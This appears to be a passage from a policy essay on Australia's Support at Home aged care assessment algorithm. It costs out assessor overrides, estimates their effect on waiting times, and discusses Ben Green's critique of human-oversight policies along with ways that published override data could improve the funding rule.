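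| Share raised by one level | People raised each year | Cost for a full year | Equivalent level 4 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | $77 million | 2,600 |
| 11.7%, the rate at which Japan's boards raised renewals in early 2016 | 23,400 | $181 million | 6,100 |
| 15% | 30,000 | $232 million | 7,800 |
| Everyone | 200,000 | $1.55 billion | 52,000 |

These figures are too high in one respect, because the department's total of more than 200,000 covers more than ongoing home care. It is also for 2024–25, before Support at Home began. *Assessments for aged care*, from the official statistics site GEN Aged Care Data, counts both home support and comprehensive assessments, some of which lead only to entry-level help or a nursing home. If half of all assessments produced an ongoing level, which is only an assumption, raising 5% of those would cost about $39 million.

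The cost per person could be higher. Moving someone from level 7 to level 8 costs about $20,000 a year, and the average gap between neighbouring levels is about $9,600. At that average, 10,000 increases would cost $96 million. Moving someone from the entry-level scheme to level 1 adds about $10,700, minus what the entry-level help would have cost.

The annual cost also grows, because people keep their new level after the first year. If they keep it for three years on average, three years' worth of increases eventually overlap, and raising the level of 5% of people costs about $232 million a year instead of $77 million.

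The government might recover some of this money through lower spending on nursing homes. According to the Inspector-General's figures, a year in a nursing home costs taxpayers about $93,000 more than a year of support at home. Giving 10,000 people an increase would cover its first-year cost if it kept about 830 of them, or one in twelve, out of nursing homes for a year, but nobody knows whether one extra level of support would do that.

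Egan reports that Rae put the cost of Ruston's bill at $6 billion to $11 billion. If that estimate covers four years, as Australian budget estimates usually do, and everyone keeps their increase throughout, the first year's group would receive four years of extra funding, the next group three, and so on. On these assumptions, assessors would have to raise about 39% of the 200,000 people assessed each year by one level for the cost to reach $6 billion, and about 71% for it to reach $11 billion. Raising 5% would cost about $773 million over the four years.

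Assessors might also raise people by more than one level, and some of those assessed before the bill would get more money too. So Rae's estimate isn't impossible, but it is for something close to full discretion, used very generously. It is not a reason to reject a one-level limit or an override that needs a second signature.

### How the money becomes waiting time

Under a capped budget, raising Joan's level uses money that would otherwise fund a place for someone in the queue. The government released 83,000 additional places in 2025–26, or about 227 a day. If overrides used the money for 2,600 places, people at the back of the queue would wait about 11 days longer; for 7,800 places, they would wait about five weeks longer.

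Aged Care Insite reports 32,000 new places for 2026–27. At that slower rate, 2,600 places are about one month of new supply, and 7,800 are about three months. The real delay would be shorter, because places also become free when people die or move into nursing homes.

Rae also said the bill would lengthen waits by around five months. At the 2025–26 rate, five months' worth of places is about 34,600, which would cost roughly $1 billion a year at level 4 prices. One-level increases would cost that much only if about two-thirds of the people assessed received one.

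The government could protect people in the queue by setting aside a separate sum for exceptions. A reserve of $77 million would pay for 10,000 one-level increases for a full year. But it might run out before the financial year ended in June, which could create the unequal treatment that the algorithm was supposed to end. Joan could get level 4 in August, while Frank, with the same needs and evidence, was refused the following May.

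### When oversight makes a bad tool acceptable

Allowing overrides could also make it easier for the government to keep a bad algorithm. Ben Green makes a general version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

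Green found two flaws in the policies. They rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people usually can't. As a result, the policies make faulty tools look safe enough to use. Agencies and software companies can point to the person overseeing the algorithm, and may escape blame when that person fails to prevent harm.

Support at Home has so far had the opposite problem, because the government defended the tool without offering an override. But the escalation pathway could serve the purpose Green describes. Rae called it a "practical, responsible safety net", and a government source described the editing function to HelloCare as a "layer of protection". If the pathway changes 200 results a year, ministers will be able to say that a human can step in, even though the grid still determines everyone else's result.

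Green's claim about people's abilities goes further than some of the evidence from public services supports. The judge in Wisconsin made fewer errors than a fixed bail formula, and social workers in Colorado did well when they could see a score. Much of the research on human oversight also concerns tools that make predictions, which the aged care grid does not. His warning about legitimacy doesn't depend on these differences, because even a skilled reviewer can't repair a rule by changing a few hundred results.

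He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For Support at Home, this would have meant testing the final algorithm, and any override, before November 2025. That date has passed, but the department could still test the escalation pathway on sample cases before January.

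Ruston makes the opposite mistake about exceptions when she says, "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't," after the government had added the rule for motor neurone disease and the editing function. A formula can suit most people and fail some, so adding an exception doesn't show that the whole formula is broken. The important question is whether the government uses the exceptions to improve the formula.

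### Using overrides to improve the rule

Recorded overrides can show where a rule is wrong, which is the best reply to Green. Japan used its boards' past decisions to build a correction for dementia into its software. In Australia, suppose 400 people on level 3 have failing sight, and assessors seek an increase for 120 of them (30%) but for only 3% of other people with the same scores. That would strongly suggest that the scored questions miss something about sight loss. The department could add a question, which could also help the 280 people whose assessors didn't seek an increase.

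The department would have to publish more than the number of overrides for anyone outside it to find such a pattern. Researchers would need to know how many people had each combination of scores, how many of those people had an override attempted, and what level each person ended up on. They would also need the reasons sorted into standard categories, because free-text notes are hard to count and could identify people.

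The report should count refusals as well as approvals. If the department turned down 300 requests about dementia because dementia isn't exceptional, counting only approvals would leave out the clearest evidence of a fault. The report should also record who started each request, because a pattern that comes from assessors is better evidence about the rule than one that comes mainly from providers, who have a financial interest.

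The figures should show how overrides vary between assessors and between organisations. If nearly all assessors override the result upward for people with failing sight, the rule is probably at fault. If one organisation accounts for 110 of the 120 requests, its training or motives may be a better explanation. The department could publish these comparisons without naming assessors, and give approved researchers access to more detailed records where numbers are small enough to identify someone.

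Overrides can reveal only the problems that somebody notices. To find people like Frank, and people whose levels are too high, the department would still need clinicians to check a random sample of results that nobody challenged.

A very narrow pathway might produce too little information to be useful. If it handled 1,000 cases a year, spread evenly over 50 reasons, each reason would appear only 20 times a year. An override that more assessors could use would reveal patterns sooner but cost more.

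Publishing the data wouldn't force the department to act on it, but Parliament could require a public response whenever, say, 50 requests in a year cited the same missing fact. The department would have to add the fact to the formula or explain why it shouldn't count, and give the cost of including it. Outside experts with the full specification of the algorithm could check that cost by running the proposed change on past assessments.
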